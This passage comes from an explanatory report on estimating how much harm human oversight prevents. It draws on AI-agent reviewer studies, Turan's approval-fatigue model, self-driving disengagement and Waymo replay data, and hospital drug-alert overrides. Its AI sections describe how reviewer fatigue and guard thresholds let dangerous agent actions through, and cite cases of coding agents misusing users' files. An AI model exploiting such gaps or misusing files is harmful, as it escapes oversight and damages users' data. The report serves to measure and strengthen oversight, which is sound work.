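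The catch rate also can't be inferred from how much checking people do. In 65 of Dissanayake and colleagues' 71 cases, participants checked the code in some way beyond the mandatory test, but many of those checks, such as rerunning the example provided, were too general to find the defect. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 5 of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Participants' confidence ratings are not a much better guide, since they were 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived.

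The display may also affect how many failures people catch. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge the finished work of an agent that browses the web. The employees identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap. In a follow-up with 12 other employees, a redesigned interface made little difference to accuracy (77% against 73%). But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

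### When more oversight makes reviewers worse

Reviewing too many requests can lower the catch rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a test by Anthropic, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers of agent-written code approved more of it as they gained experience.

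Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of what such fatigue does to safety. A guard, which is software that screens the agent's actions, gives each action a risk score. It allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a human. Lowering the threshold means that the guard itself lets fewer dangerous actions through, but the human has more to review. After $\ell$ reviews, the human catches a dangerous action with probability

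$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to include many hard cases, and varied the threshold. The safest setting escalated fewer than three quarters of them:

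| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results are simulated. The risk scores came from fixed rules and a real language model, but the reviewer who tires is the equation above, and Turan chose its shape instead of fitting it to data from people. Turan also found only moderate agreement among three reviewers about which actions were risky, but those reviewers were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person. Turan acknowledges these limits and describes the finding as a reason to run a human study.

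The evidence from people supports part of Turan's model. Anthropic's figures suggest that catch rates fall over a long session, but its testers caught only about 17% when fresh, while the reviewer in Turan's model starts at 100%. In Yan's study, people who saw 10 requests did no better than people who saw 18, although 18 may be too few to tire anyone. Some teams probably ask their reviewers to look at too much, but they can't use Turan's table to work out the right amount.

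Fatigue can also make the number of refusals fall as harm rises. For example, an agent might attempt 125 actions, 10 of them dangerous, under Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25. If a guard escalates 25 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the result is 8 refusals and 2 harms. If the guard instead escalates all 125, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, the reviewer looks at every action but catches only about 5 of the dangerous ones and misses about 5.

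### Estimating the catch rate

A team can estimate its own catch rate by planting failures that look real but can do no damage. For example, the agent might ask to delete what appears to be a production database but is really a disposable copy. If users stop 60 of 100 planted failures, the catch rate is about 0.6, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.7. If the same users also stopped 12 real failures during the test, the agent made about $12/0.6 = 20$ harmful attempts, and about 8 got through. Catch rates between 0.5 and 0.7 would put the number that got through between about 5 and 12. Including the planted failures in the ordinary intervention count would inflate it.

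The estimate holds only for failures similar to the planted ones. Catch rates can be as far apart as 8% and 75%, so the estimate can depend heavily on which failures are planted. Planting can also make people more alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because only six people contributed to it. Participants also fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results, though practice could explain some of the increase. A team that wants to know the normal catch rate should therefore plant failures rarely and wait until the measurement is over before telling people how they did.

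Planting failures only tests whether humans catch the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. To find other mistakes, a team can check later for files that someone had to restore, passwords that turned up in the wrong place, or code that broke after release. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compiles 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the timing was known, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases and later in 10%. In the remaining 8%, the affected user stayed unaware, and the report typically came from a security researcher. Like other public incident records, these reports probably understate how often harm is noticed late or never, and users who noticed harm immediately may still have been too late to stop it.

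Some harm never comes to light by itself, so the team should also examine a random sample of the sessions in which nobody intervened. Even a large sample may give only a rough estimate. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of software bugs in AI compilers, used a model to filter a large set of bug reports, and two people then checked 600 of the reports it had discarded. They found 4 that it should have kept, which scales up to about 45 misses among all the discarded reports (95% interval 14 to 111). The filter had therefore kept somewhere between 70% and 95% of the relevant reports. Harm from agents may be much rarer than 4 in 600, and finding none in 600 sessions would only show, by the rule of three, that the rate is probably below 1 in 200.

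Two reviewers who work independently can also estimate how many failures they have both missed. Suppose they read the same session logs, including the attempts that users stopped, and one finds 30 failures, the other 24, with 18 in common. The first reviewer found 18 of the second reviewer's 24, which suggests a catch rate of 75%. If 30 failures are 75% of the total, the total is 40:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

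Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of failures each reviewer found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together they found 36 different failures, so they missed about 4. If users had stopped 16 of the failures while the agent was running, their catch rate would be 16 out of 40, or 40%.

Ecologists use this method to count animals, by catching some, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how software engineers have borrowed it to estimate the defects left after an inspection. The paper uses Chapman's version of the formula, $(n_1+1)(n_2+1)/(m+1)-1$, which gives 39.8 here.

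The method assumes that a failure one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find, but it usually is harder, because some failures are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 60 failures, and 20 of them leave no trace in the logs. The reviewers could find 30 and 24 of the other 40, with 18 in common, and would still estimate a total of 40. Users would then have caught 16 of the 60 failures, or 27%, rather than the estimated 40%, and missed 44 rather than 24.

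Using more reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers with 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model several times turned up no additional errors. If two runs find the same errors, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $m$ are equal, and the formula implies that no errors are left to find. Choosing reviewers who work differently is therefore better, such as one person who reads the logs and another who inspects the files and databases the agent changed.

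False alarms bias the estimate upwards. If the 6 failures that only the second reviewer found were all false alarms, the correct calculation is $30 \times 18/18 = 30$, and the original estimate was a third too high. The reviewers should agree on which failures are real before applying the formula. They can also test the method on logs with a known number of planted failures, much as Briand and colleagues tested it on documents with 15 to 29 known defects.

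### Interventions that do damage

Precautionary interventions can cause harm, which the model so far leaves out. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database can leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish, and a mistaken correction can spoil good work.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of damage with automated interventions. The researchers trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent was about to fail its task. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. Given one run that would fail and one that would succeed, the critic rated the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time.

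The interventions still made some agents much worse. On a set of multi-step research questions, an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without interventions and between 35% and 39% with them. All the damage on these questions came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded right away. After a single rollback, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and tried something else.

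Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three quantities. Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails when left alone, $r$ the share of those failures that interventions rescue, and $d$ the share of successful runs that interventions spoil. Then

$$\Delta\text{Success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

and interventions help only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot of 50 simulated household tasks, an agent failed about 89% of the time, and interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. The threshold was therefore 82%, so interventions should have helped slightly, and they did. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points. If the agent had failed only half the time, with $r$ and $d$ unchanged, the same interventions would have cut its success rate by 22 points. As an agent improves, there are fewer failures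 to rescue and more good runs to spoil.

In the model of harm, this adds a term. If a share $e$ of precautionary interventions causes harm, then

$$H = (1-c)F + eP$$

With $e = 0.05$, realised harm under release A doubles from 2 to 4, and supervisors cause half of it. Reducing precautionary interventions can then improve safety, but a lower intervention count doesn't show whether precautionary interventions or catches fell.

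Vasudev and colleagues' study is not a sound source for a value of $e$, because it measured failed tasks rather than harm and tested three agents with two very simple kinds of intervention, none made by a human. A person who knows what the task is for may do much less damage than those interventions did, or more if they step in without having followed the agent's work. Before switching interventions on, Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run both with and without them. The same comparison would work for human supervisors if the unsupervised runs take place where the agent can do no harm.

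## Finding out which interventions prevented harm: self-driving cars

A company that tests a self-driving car on public roads usually puts a trained driver in it, who takes over when something looks wrong. A disengagement occurs when the driver or the system itself switches off self-driving during a drive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report their disengagements from 2014 until it replaced the rule in 2026, and it published the reports. Companies also had to report crashes, so outsiders could check whether the number of interventions was related to harm. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has also estimated how many of its drivers' take-overs prevented a collision.

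### What companies had to report

California defined a disengagement as an event in which the car's technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately, according to the definition quoted in *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025). Each year, companies listed every disengagement with its date, the vehicle, the type of road, a description of the cause, and who or what had switched the system off. They also reported the miles each car had driven. Crash reports were due within ten days and went into a separate database.

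Under this definition, the companies decided which take-overs were necessary for safety. They also filled in the forms differently from one another. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues noted in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* that Bosch and GM's subsidiary Cruise recorded all their early disengagements as planned tests, although the events seem to have occurred naturally.

Companies and journalists still used the disengagement rate as a measure of progress. Waymo's *accelerating pace of learning* (2017) reported that safety-related disengagements had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 miles in a year, and called this "a marked improvement". By 2019 Waymo's rate had fallen to about 0.08. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) warns that companies had different thresholds for reporting disengagements. Some people convert the rate into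 a crash rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats one disengagement per 60,000 miles as equivalent to one accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, which assumes 13 to 50 disengagements per accident.

### Driver-initiated and system-initiated disengagements

The system switches itself off when it detects a problem, such as a failed sensor or a lost connection, and hands the driving to a human. This is an escalation, so a higher count may only mean that the car has become better at detecting its own faults. A driver who switches the system off has seen something the car may not have detected. How often drivers do this depends on the car, the traffic and how much they trust the car.

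The two kinds of disengagement also differ in how often a crash follows. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) covers all 26 crashes that companies reported between September 2014 and March 2017. Six came after the driver had switched the system off, and none after the system had switched itself off. But the software detected the coming collision and reacted to it in only 3 of the 26 crashes, so these counts don't show that the cars always handed over in time.

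Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found that months with more system-initiated disengagements per mile also had more driver-initiated ones, with a correlation of 0.73. They attribute this to trust, since drivers who have seen the system disengage are quicker to take over. That may be right, but the data came from only two companies. Mercedes-Benz's cars disengaged about once a mile and Google's about once every thousand miles, a difference large enough that it could produce much of the correlation by itself. Difficult roads would also cause more disengagements of both kinds.

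The mix of driver-initiated and system-initiated disengagements has changed a lot. Drivers started about half of Waymo's disengagements up to November 2016, and 86% of those that all companies reported for 2022 and 2023. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study in which system-initiated disengagements became rarer while the rate of driver-initiated ones stayed high. The total can therefore fall even if drivers step in just as often. The records are also hard to interpret. Boggs and colleagues analysed 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, and later papers disagree on whether drivers started 25% or 75% of them.

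### How often a crash follows a disengagement

Two figures from the early reports are often cited: 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash, and 23% of crashes involved a disengagement. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) credits both to Banerjee and colleagues, but they give only the 0.8% figure, which doesn't measure what it appears to.

Banerjee and colleagues counted 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes, and wrote that 42 of the disengagements led to accidents. But 42 is the total number of crashes, including those without a disengagement. The disengagement data also end in November 2016, whereas the crashes seem to run well into 2017, since Favarò and colleagues found only 26 up to March of that year.

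The 23% probably comes from Favarò and colleagues' table, because 6 of 26 is 23%. Those six are also the crashes to divide by the number of disengagements, which gives about 0.1%, or roughly one crash per 900 disengagements. This rate is a seventh of the usual figure.

| Crashes included | Period | Disengagements | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (Banerjee and colleagues) | From September 2014; disengagements to November 2016, crashes apparently later | 5,328 | 42 | 7.9 |
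| All (Favarò and colleagues) | September 2014 to March 2017 | 5,326 | 26 | 4.9 |
| Only those after a disengagement (Favarò and colleagues) | September 2014 to March 2017 | 5,326 | 6 | 1.1 |
| All (Boggs and colleagues) | September 2014 to November 2018 | 159,840 | 124 | 0.8 |

The last row uses totals that *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* gives for Boggs and colleagues' data. Compared with the first row, crashes tripled while disengagements rose thirtyfold, so crashes per disengagement fell by 90%. A later paper by Favarò and colleagues reports one crash per 178 disengagements, or 5.6 per 1,000. Estimates of crashes from disengagements can therefore differ tenfold depending on which published ratio is used.

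Even the six crashes are in some doubt. Three of them fall in the 2016 reporting year, but IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reported that none of the disengagements in that year's reports had resulted in an accident. Perhaps the companies thought those crashes would have happened even without the disengagements.

The share of crashes that involved a disengagement is steadier. Song and colleagues looked at 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself, and a disengagement occurred in 24% of them. In these crashes the collision was the very next event after the disengagement 68% of the time. (This does not mean that 68% of disengagements end in a collision, because the calculation starts from crashes.)

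So about three quarters of the crashes don't appear in the disengagement count. Many were rear-end collisions in which another car hit a self-driving car that had stopped or was slowing down, and companies blamed the self-driving car in few of them. But a self-driving car can help cause a crash without being blamed for it. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo car that stopped before a right turn and then crept forward to see the traffic. The driver behind thought it was making the turn and drove into it.

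A disengagement just before a crash is also ambiguous. In another case, a Waymo car was yielding to a pedestrian without stopping when the test driver took over as a precaution and braked. A car changing lanes behind the Waymo then hit it. The take-over may have protected the pedestrian, or it may have caused a collision that the software would have avoided. The crash report doesn't show which, because it describes only what happened with the driver in control.

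### Is the disengagement rate a safety indicator?

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that the disengagement rate is not a measure of safety, and that treating it as one is potentially dangerous. They accept that many disengagements are near misses, which engineers should study. In earlier work, they showed that standard software reliability models can forecast Waymo's disengagement rate quite well from 51 months of data. They recommend such forecasts for planning road tests, but object to using them to decide whether a car is safe.

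One of their reasons is that drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, because the car would have coped or the ride is merely uncomfortable. At other times, neither the driver nor the car notices a danger, and they avoid harm only by luck. Zhao and colleagues expect these errors to change as the software improves, because a driver who rarely has to act will pay less attention and be slower to believe that the car needs help. The share of failures that drivers catch would then change along with the number of failures.

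They also point out that a downward trend doesn't guarantee that every update is an improvement. Suppose nine updates each cut the number of dangerous failures by a tenth, and the tenth update doubles it. A forecast based on the first nine would rate the newest version, which people are about to share the road with, as the safest so far until the failures occurred.

California's records allow a rough test of the argument. The disengagement totals and mileages below come from Banerjee and colleagues, and the crashes come from Favarò and colleagues' list. The fourth column shows how many crashes each company would have had at the average ratio of one crash per 205 disengagements.

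| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Crashes at the average ratio | Crashes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | 1,918 | 2,067 | 10 | 0 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,412 | 1,360 | 7 | 0 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 572 | 3 | 1 |
| Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 1 | 2 |
| Waymo | 1,060,200 | 464 | 2 | 22 |

Companies' crash counts rose with the miles they drove, not with their disengagements. Bosch had more than four times as many disengagements as Waymo but no crashes, presumably because it drove less than 2,000 miles.

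Disengagements per mile aren't a reliable measure of safety either. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) reports that Waymo and Cruise both had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles over the two years to November 2019. From 2015 to 2019, Waymo had 15 crashes per million miles and Cruise had 67. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco, where driving is harder, so its software may have been no worse than Waymo's. But the disengagement rates didn't reflect the difference in crashes, whether it came from the software or the roads. In two months of 2017, Cruise had more crashes than disengagements, according to figures from Consumer Watchdog, a California nonprofit.

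The fairest comparison follows one company over time. Waymo's disengagements per mile fell by 76% between the first reporting period (September 2014 to November 2015) and the second (the following twelve months). Excluding crashes in which a human was driving all along, its crashes rose from 9 to 10, but it drove more miles, so its crash rate fell from about 21 to 16 per million miles. That fall could easily be due to chance. If the crash rate had fallen as steeply as the disengagement rate, there would have been about three crashes in the second period instead of ten.

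The evidence that drivers become less alert is weaker. Banerjee and colleagues found that drivers' reaction times rose as the cars accumulated miles, but the correlations were only 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz.

All these comparisons are limited because most of the crashes were minor and another driver usually hit the self-driving car. The disengagement rate might still track rarer, worse crashes that are the car's own fault, but the records contain too few of those to tell. On this evidence, Zhao and colleagues are right that nobody should use the rate to rank companies or approve an update. Individual take-overs can be informative if somebody works out what would have happened without them.

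### Replaying a take-over in simulation

Engineers use counterfactual simulation to find out which interventions prevented harm. They reconstruct the moment of the take-over and let the software carry on driving in simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes Waymo's method.

The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the driver took over, along with its sensor recordings. The engineers feed these to the driving software and compute how the car would have moved over the next few seconds. They use the software version that was running at the time, since a newer one might already have learned from the event.

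Next they check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with another road user. In this first pass, all other road users move exactly as they did in reality, which can create false collisions. Suppose the self-driving car begins to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the driver takes over and maintains speed. The car behind had no reason to brake in reality, so when the self-driving car slows down in the replay, the car behind appears to drive through it.

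When such an overlap appears, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted. The model brakes or swerves after a realistic delay and within the vehicle's limits. Waymo calibrated its models on recorded human collisions and near-collisions, with separate versions for trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. If the two still touch in the simulation, the engineers grade the contact by speed, angle and what the car hit.

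Schwall and colleagues at Waymo applied this method to 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove with trained drivers on board around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. They also included 65,000 miles that the cars drove without a driver in 2019 and 2020. They counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
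| Some risk of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Some risk of injury, an airbag in either vehicle inflates | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts did happen, but in a milder form because the driver had intervened. The other 27 did not happen. Excluding one actual contact in a car without a driver, there were 19 contacts in 6.1 million miles, and the simulation suggests that there would have been 46 if the drivers had not taken over. Realised harm was about 3 contacts per million miles and unsupervised harm about 7.5, which gives a catch rate of 59%. The drivers prevented roughly three quarters of the contacts with some risk of injury. They could do little about the most common kind of actual contact, a low-speed bump from behind.

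Waymo's drivers were better than most supervisors would be. The company chose them for their driving records, trained them, and monitored them for drowsiness, and their only job was to watch.

Hardly any take-overs prevented a contact. In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulation produced no contact, so for 27 contacts there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements, or about one every 230 miles. This count included every time the self-driving mode went off, whatever the reason. In California in the same year, Waymo reported 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. The roads differed, but the nearly sixtyfold gap is probably mostly due to different definitions of disengagement.

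Google's earlier results show that such filtering makes a large difference. For the period up to November 2015, Google reported 69 driver-initiated disengagements that it had judged necessary for safety, and it simulated all of them. Dixit and colleagues report that 13 (19%) would have ended in a collision without the take-over. A take-over from that list was therefore at least 190 times as likely to have prevented a collision as one from Waymo's unfiltered Phoenix count.

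The rate of prevented collisions per mile is more useful than a count of take-overs, because a nervous driver's unnecessary take-overs don't inflate it. Google's software would have had one such collision about every 33,000 miles in 2014 and 2015, and Waymo's about every 226,000 miles in Phoenix. This comparison is loose because the cities and simulation methods differed, but a company that kept the roads and method fixed could compare the rate across software releases.

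### Where the simulation can go wrong

The simulated people are the weakest part of the simulation. Schwall and colleagues used models that always respond the same way to the same situation, but real drivers vary and are sometimes looking at their phones. Suppose the driver behind would avoid the car 98 times out of 100. In 1,000 such cases, there would be about 20 contacts, but a model of a typical driver would avoid the car every time, so the simulation would show none.

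Small errors of this kind matter because the simulation classified so many take-overs as preventing no contact. If just one in a thousand of those 27,000 or more take-overs had in fact prevented a contact, the number of prevented contacts would double. The simulation can also overcount prevented contacts, because a real driver might have swerved in time when the simulated driver did not.

Waymo's procedure uses the human model only if the first pass shows an overlap. If the recorded paths don't cross, the procedure misses any contact that a road user would have caused by reacting badly to the simulated car, for example by swerving into its path. The second step can therefore only remove contacts, not add them.

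Some cases depend on a judgement about how one person would have behaved. In the only head-on collision in the results, a driver was going the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and wouldn't have reacted. If that assumption was wrong, the collision might not have occurred.

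The simulation also stops at the first impact, so it leaves out later ones, such as when a car is pushed into another lane and hit again. According to Schwall and colleagues, the first impact is at least as severe as any later one in 99% of police-reported crashes between vehicles on similar roads, and in 95% of the fatal ones. A larger limitation for outsiders is that they can't rerun the simulation with a slower or less attentive driver, because the behaviour models are proprietary.

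Replaying a coding agent would avoid some of these problems, because a copy of a database responds to a command exactly as the original would. The problems return when the agent's actions affect people, who might have noticed a wrong email or payment and reversed it.

### Crashes without interventions

When Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, including supervised ones, but not crashes that a supervisor prevented. The public could therefore learn something about the harm that occurred but nothing about the harm that the employees prevented.

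How many crashes supervised cars would have had without supervisors depends on the catch rate, the share of crashes that supervisors prevent. If the supervised cars have 10 crashes and the catch rate is 50%, they would have had 20 without supervisors. If the catch rate is 95%, they would have had 200. The crash reports are identical in both cases, but it would be much more reasonable for a company to remove the supervisors in the first case.

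The federal reports don't even give a rate of actual harm, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drove. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, identifies the missing mileage data as the main obstacle to calculating crash rates from the reports.

### California's new rules

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reporting. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists what companies must report instead: system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, more detail on collisions, and miles travelled. Some provisions took effect immediately and others are being phased in.

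The nearest replacement for a disengagement is a system failure, which California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies report one only if a test driver takes over because of it. The DMV dropped the old disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It says they covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. That is broader than the definition quoted earlier, and Waymo, the largest company, had read the rule as covering only certain safety-relevant take-overs. These different readings may help explain why the figures were hard to compare.

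Companies had asked for the change, arguing that reporting routine take-overs was a burden and hid the events that mattered. The requirement also made cautious companies look worse, because a company that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would report a higher rate than one that told them to wait. That gave companies a reason to discourage take-overs or report fewer of them. The evidence from Phoenix supports the companies' argument, since fewer than one take-over in a thousand prevented a contact.

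The take-overs that prevent a crash often happen because a car in working order misjudged a situation. Banerjee and colleagues attributed 64% of early disengagements to the machine-learning parts of the system, such as failing to recognise an object or to predict what another driver would do. Whether such a mistake counts as a "malfunction or degradation" will depend on how companies read the phrase and how strictly the DMV checks. A company that reads it narrowly could leave out the near misses from which outsiders could learn most about the harm cars would cause without supervision.

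Researchers also lose a long series of public data. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) cleaned the reports for 2014 to 2019 so that others could analyse them, in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*. Despite its faults, the public series was the only source from which an outsider could have noticed that two companies with the same disengagement rate had very different crash rates.

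The new data also include hard braking, which a sensor can record, so the count depends less on what a driver or a company considers unsafe. Hard braking is still a surrogate for harm. A car may brake hard because its software made a mistake or because a child ran into the road, and a car that fails to brake for the child adds nothing to the count. The mileage figures may be the most valuable addition, because anyone can use them to calculate crashes per mile.

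### Measuring crash rates directly

Measuring crashes directly avoids relying on interventions as a surrogate, but it takes a lot of driving. California now requires a company to drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can begin driverless testing, and another 50,000 before it can offer commercial service. For heavy trucks, each phase requires 500,000 miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles, while American passenger cars had about 4.4 per million miles in 2018. The DMV also asks for a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and at these distances most of the evidence has to come from that argument.

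Rarer harms require far more miles. RAND, a research institute, put the American rate in 2013 at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 4 million miles without an injury to show that its rate is lower. The death rate in 2024 was 1.2 per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need 250 million miles without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* claims that 7.14 million miles without a death put the upper bound at 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles, but the correct figure is 42.

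A comparison with human drivers has to count the same kinds of crashes for both. Waymo's Phoenix figures include contacts at walking speed, whereas an estimated 60% of human crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police. Comparing Waymo's figures with police reports of human crashes would make the self-driving cars look much worse than they are.

Crash rates also have to be compared on similar roads. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of a self-driving fleet in San Francisco. The fleet first drove in parts of the city where human drivers crash less than average. After its commercial launch, it moved to areas where human drivers' crash rate was more than 30% above the county average. Such a move could raise a fleet's crashes per mile even if its software had improved.

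Software updates are a further problem, because a fleet may receive many of them while it drives 50 million miles, and its crash rate is then an average over all the versions. That average can show that the programme as a whole is doing better than human drivers, but it is weak evidence about last week's release. A company could count only the miles driven since the last major change, but the margin of error would be much wider.

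Outsiders also need the data, and by December 2025 only one company, Waymo, had published enough for a rigorous analysis, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Waymo has released its crash data and its mileage by small map area since late 2024. Scanlon and all his co-authors work for Waymo, and they recommend peer review and access for independent researchers, partly to guard against bias.

When no human can take over, realised and unsupervised harm are the same, so a driverless fleet's crash rate measures unsupervised harm without any simulation. But a company can't observe that rate until it has removed the driver. It has to base its first decision to do so on supervised driving, replays of take-overs and closed-track tests.

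## Reviewing overrides one by one: hospital drug alerts

Researchers judge whether a doctor was right to override a drug alert by reading the patient's records, because they can't replay the patient's care in simulation the way Waymo replays a take-over. They have done this for thousands of alerts, and in a few studies they also checked whether the patient was harmed.

In most American hospitals, doctors order drugs on a computer that checks each order against the patient's record. The software warns them if the dose looks dangerous, the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug, or the drug interacts badly with another the patient takes. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the warning and prescribe the drug anyway. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* concludes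 that these systems reduce medication errors and, with less certainty, that they reduce adverse drug events, which are injuries from the use of a drug.

A test driver takes over to stop the machine from doing something, whereas a doctor who overrides a drug alert goes ahead despite the machine's warning, so the override may itself be the error. A count of overrides includes both sensible responses to pointless alerts and dangerous decisions. With AI agents, the closest parallel is a user who lets an action go ahead after a guard has flagged it.

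Accepting an alert can also be a mistake. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs with often-overridden alerts, and only 28 were clinically relevant. Doctors had accepted 182, so at least 154 of the accepted alerts were irrelevant. Some patients may have gone without a drug they needed as a result, and counting overrides would not detect this harm.

### How often doctors override, and how often they are right

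Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Overall override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. The results for individual types of alert vary even more:

| Type of alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug already prescribed | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
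| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

The 0% comes from just 15 overrides, but the rates vary widely even without it. Within a single hospital, Nanji, Seger and colleagues judged 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts appropriate, compared with 2.2% for kidney alerts (*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, 2017).

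Override rates also differ between hospitals. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards override 69% of 199 alerts. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) report that doctors at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, so many of the alerts were probably false alarms. But doctors also overrode 98.5% of the alerts that mentioned a potentially life-threatening reaction. Some told the researchers that they expect the alerts and select a meaningless reason for overriding them.

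The override rate also depends on how forceful the alerts are. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54%, and reminders 1%. The three levels covered different problems, which explains some of the gap, but a hospital could cut its override rate by raising the level of its alerts.

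Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own alert software with a commercial system in 2015, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. In Poly and colleagues' table, the share of kidney alerts that its intensive care doctors overrode rose from 74% to 97%, and the share of those overrides that reviewers judged appropriate rose from 27% to 88%. The second increase probably had more to do with the new alerts than with better judgment by the doctors. About half of the later overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old software had no kidney alerts, and most of the new warnings were clinically insignificant.

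### Two studies in primary care

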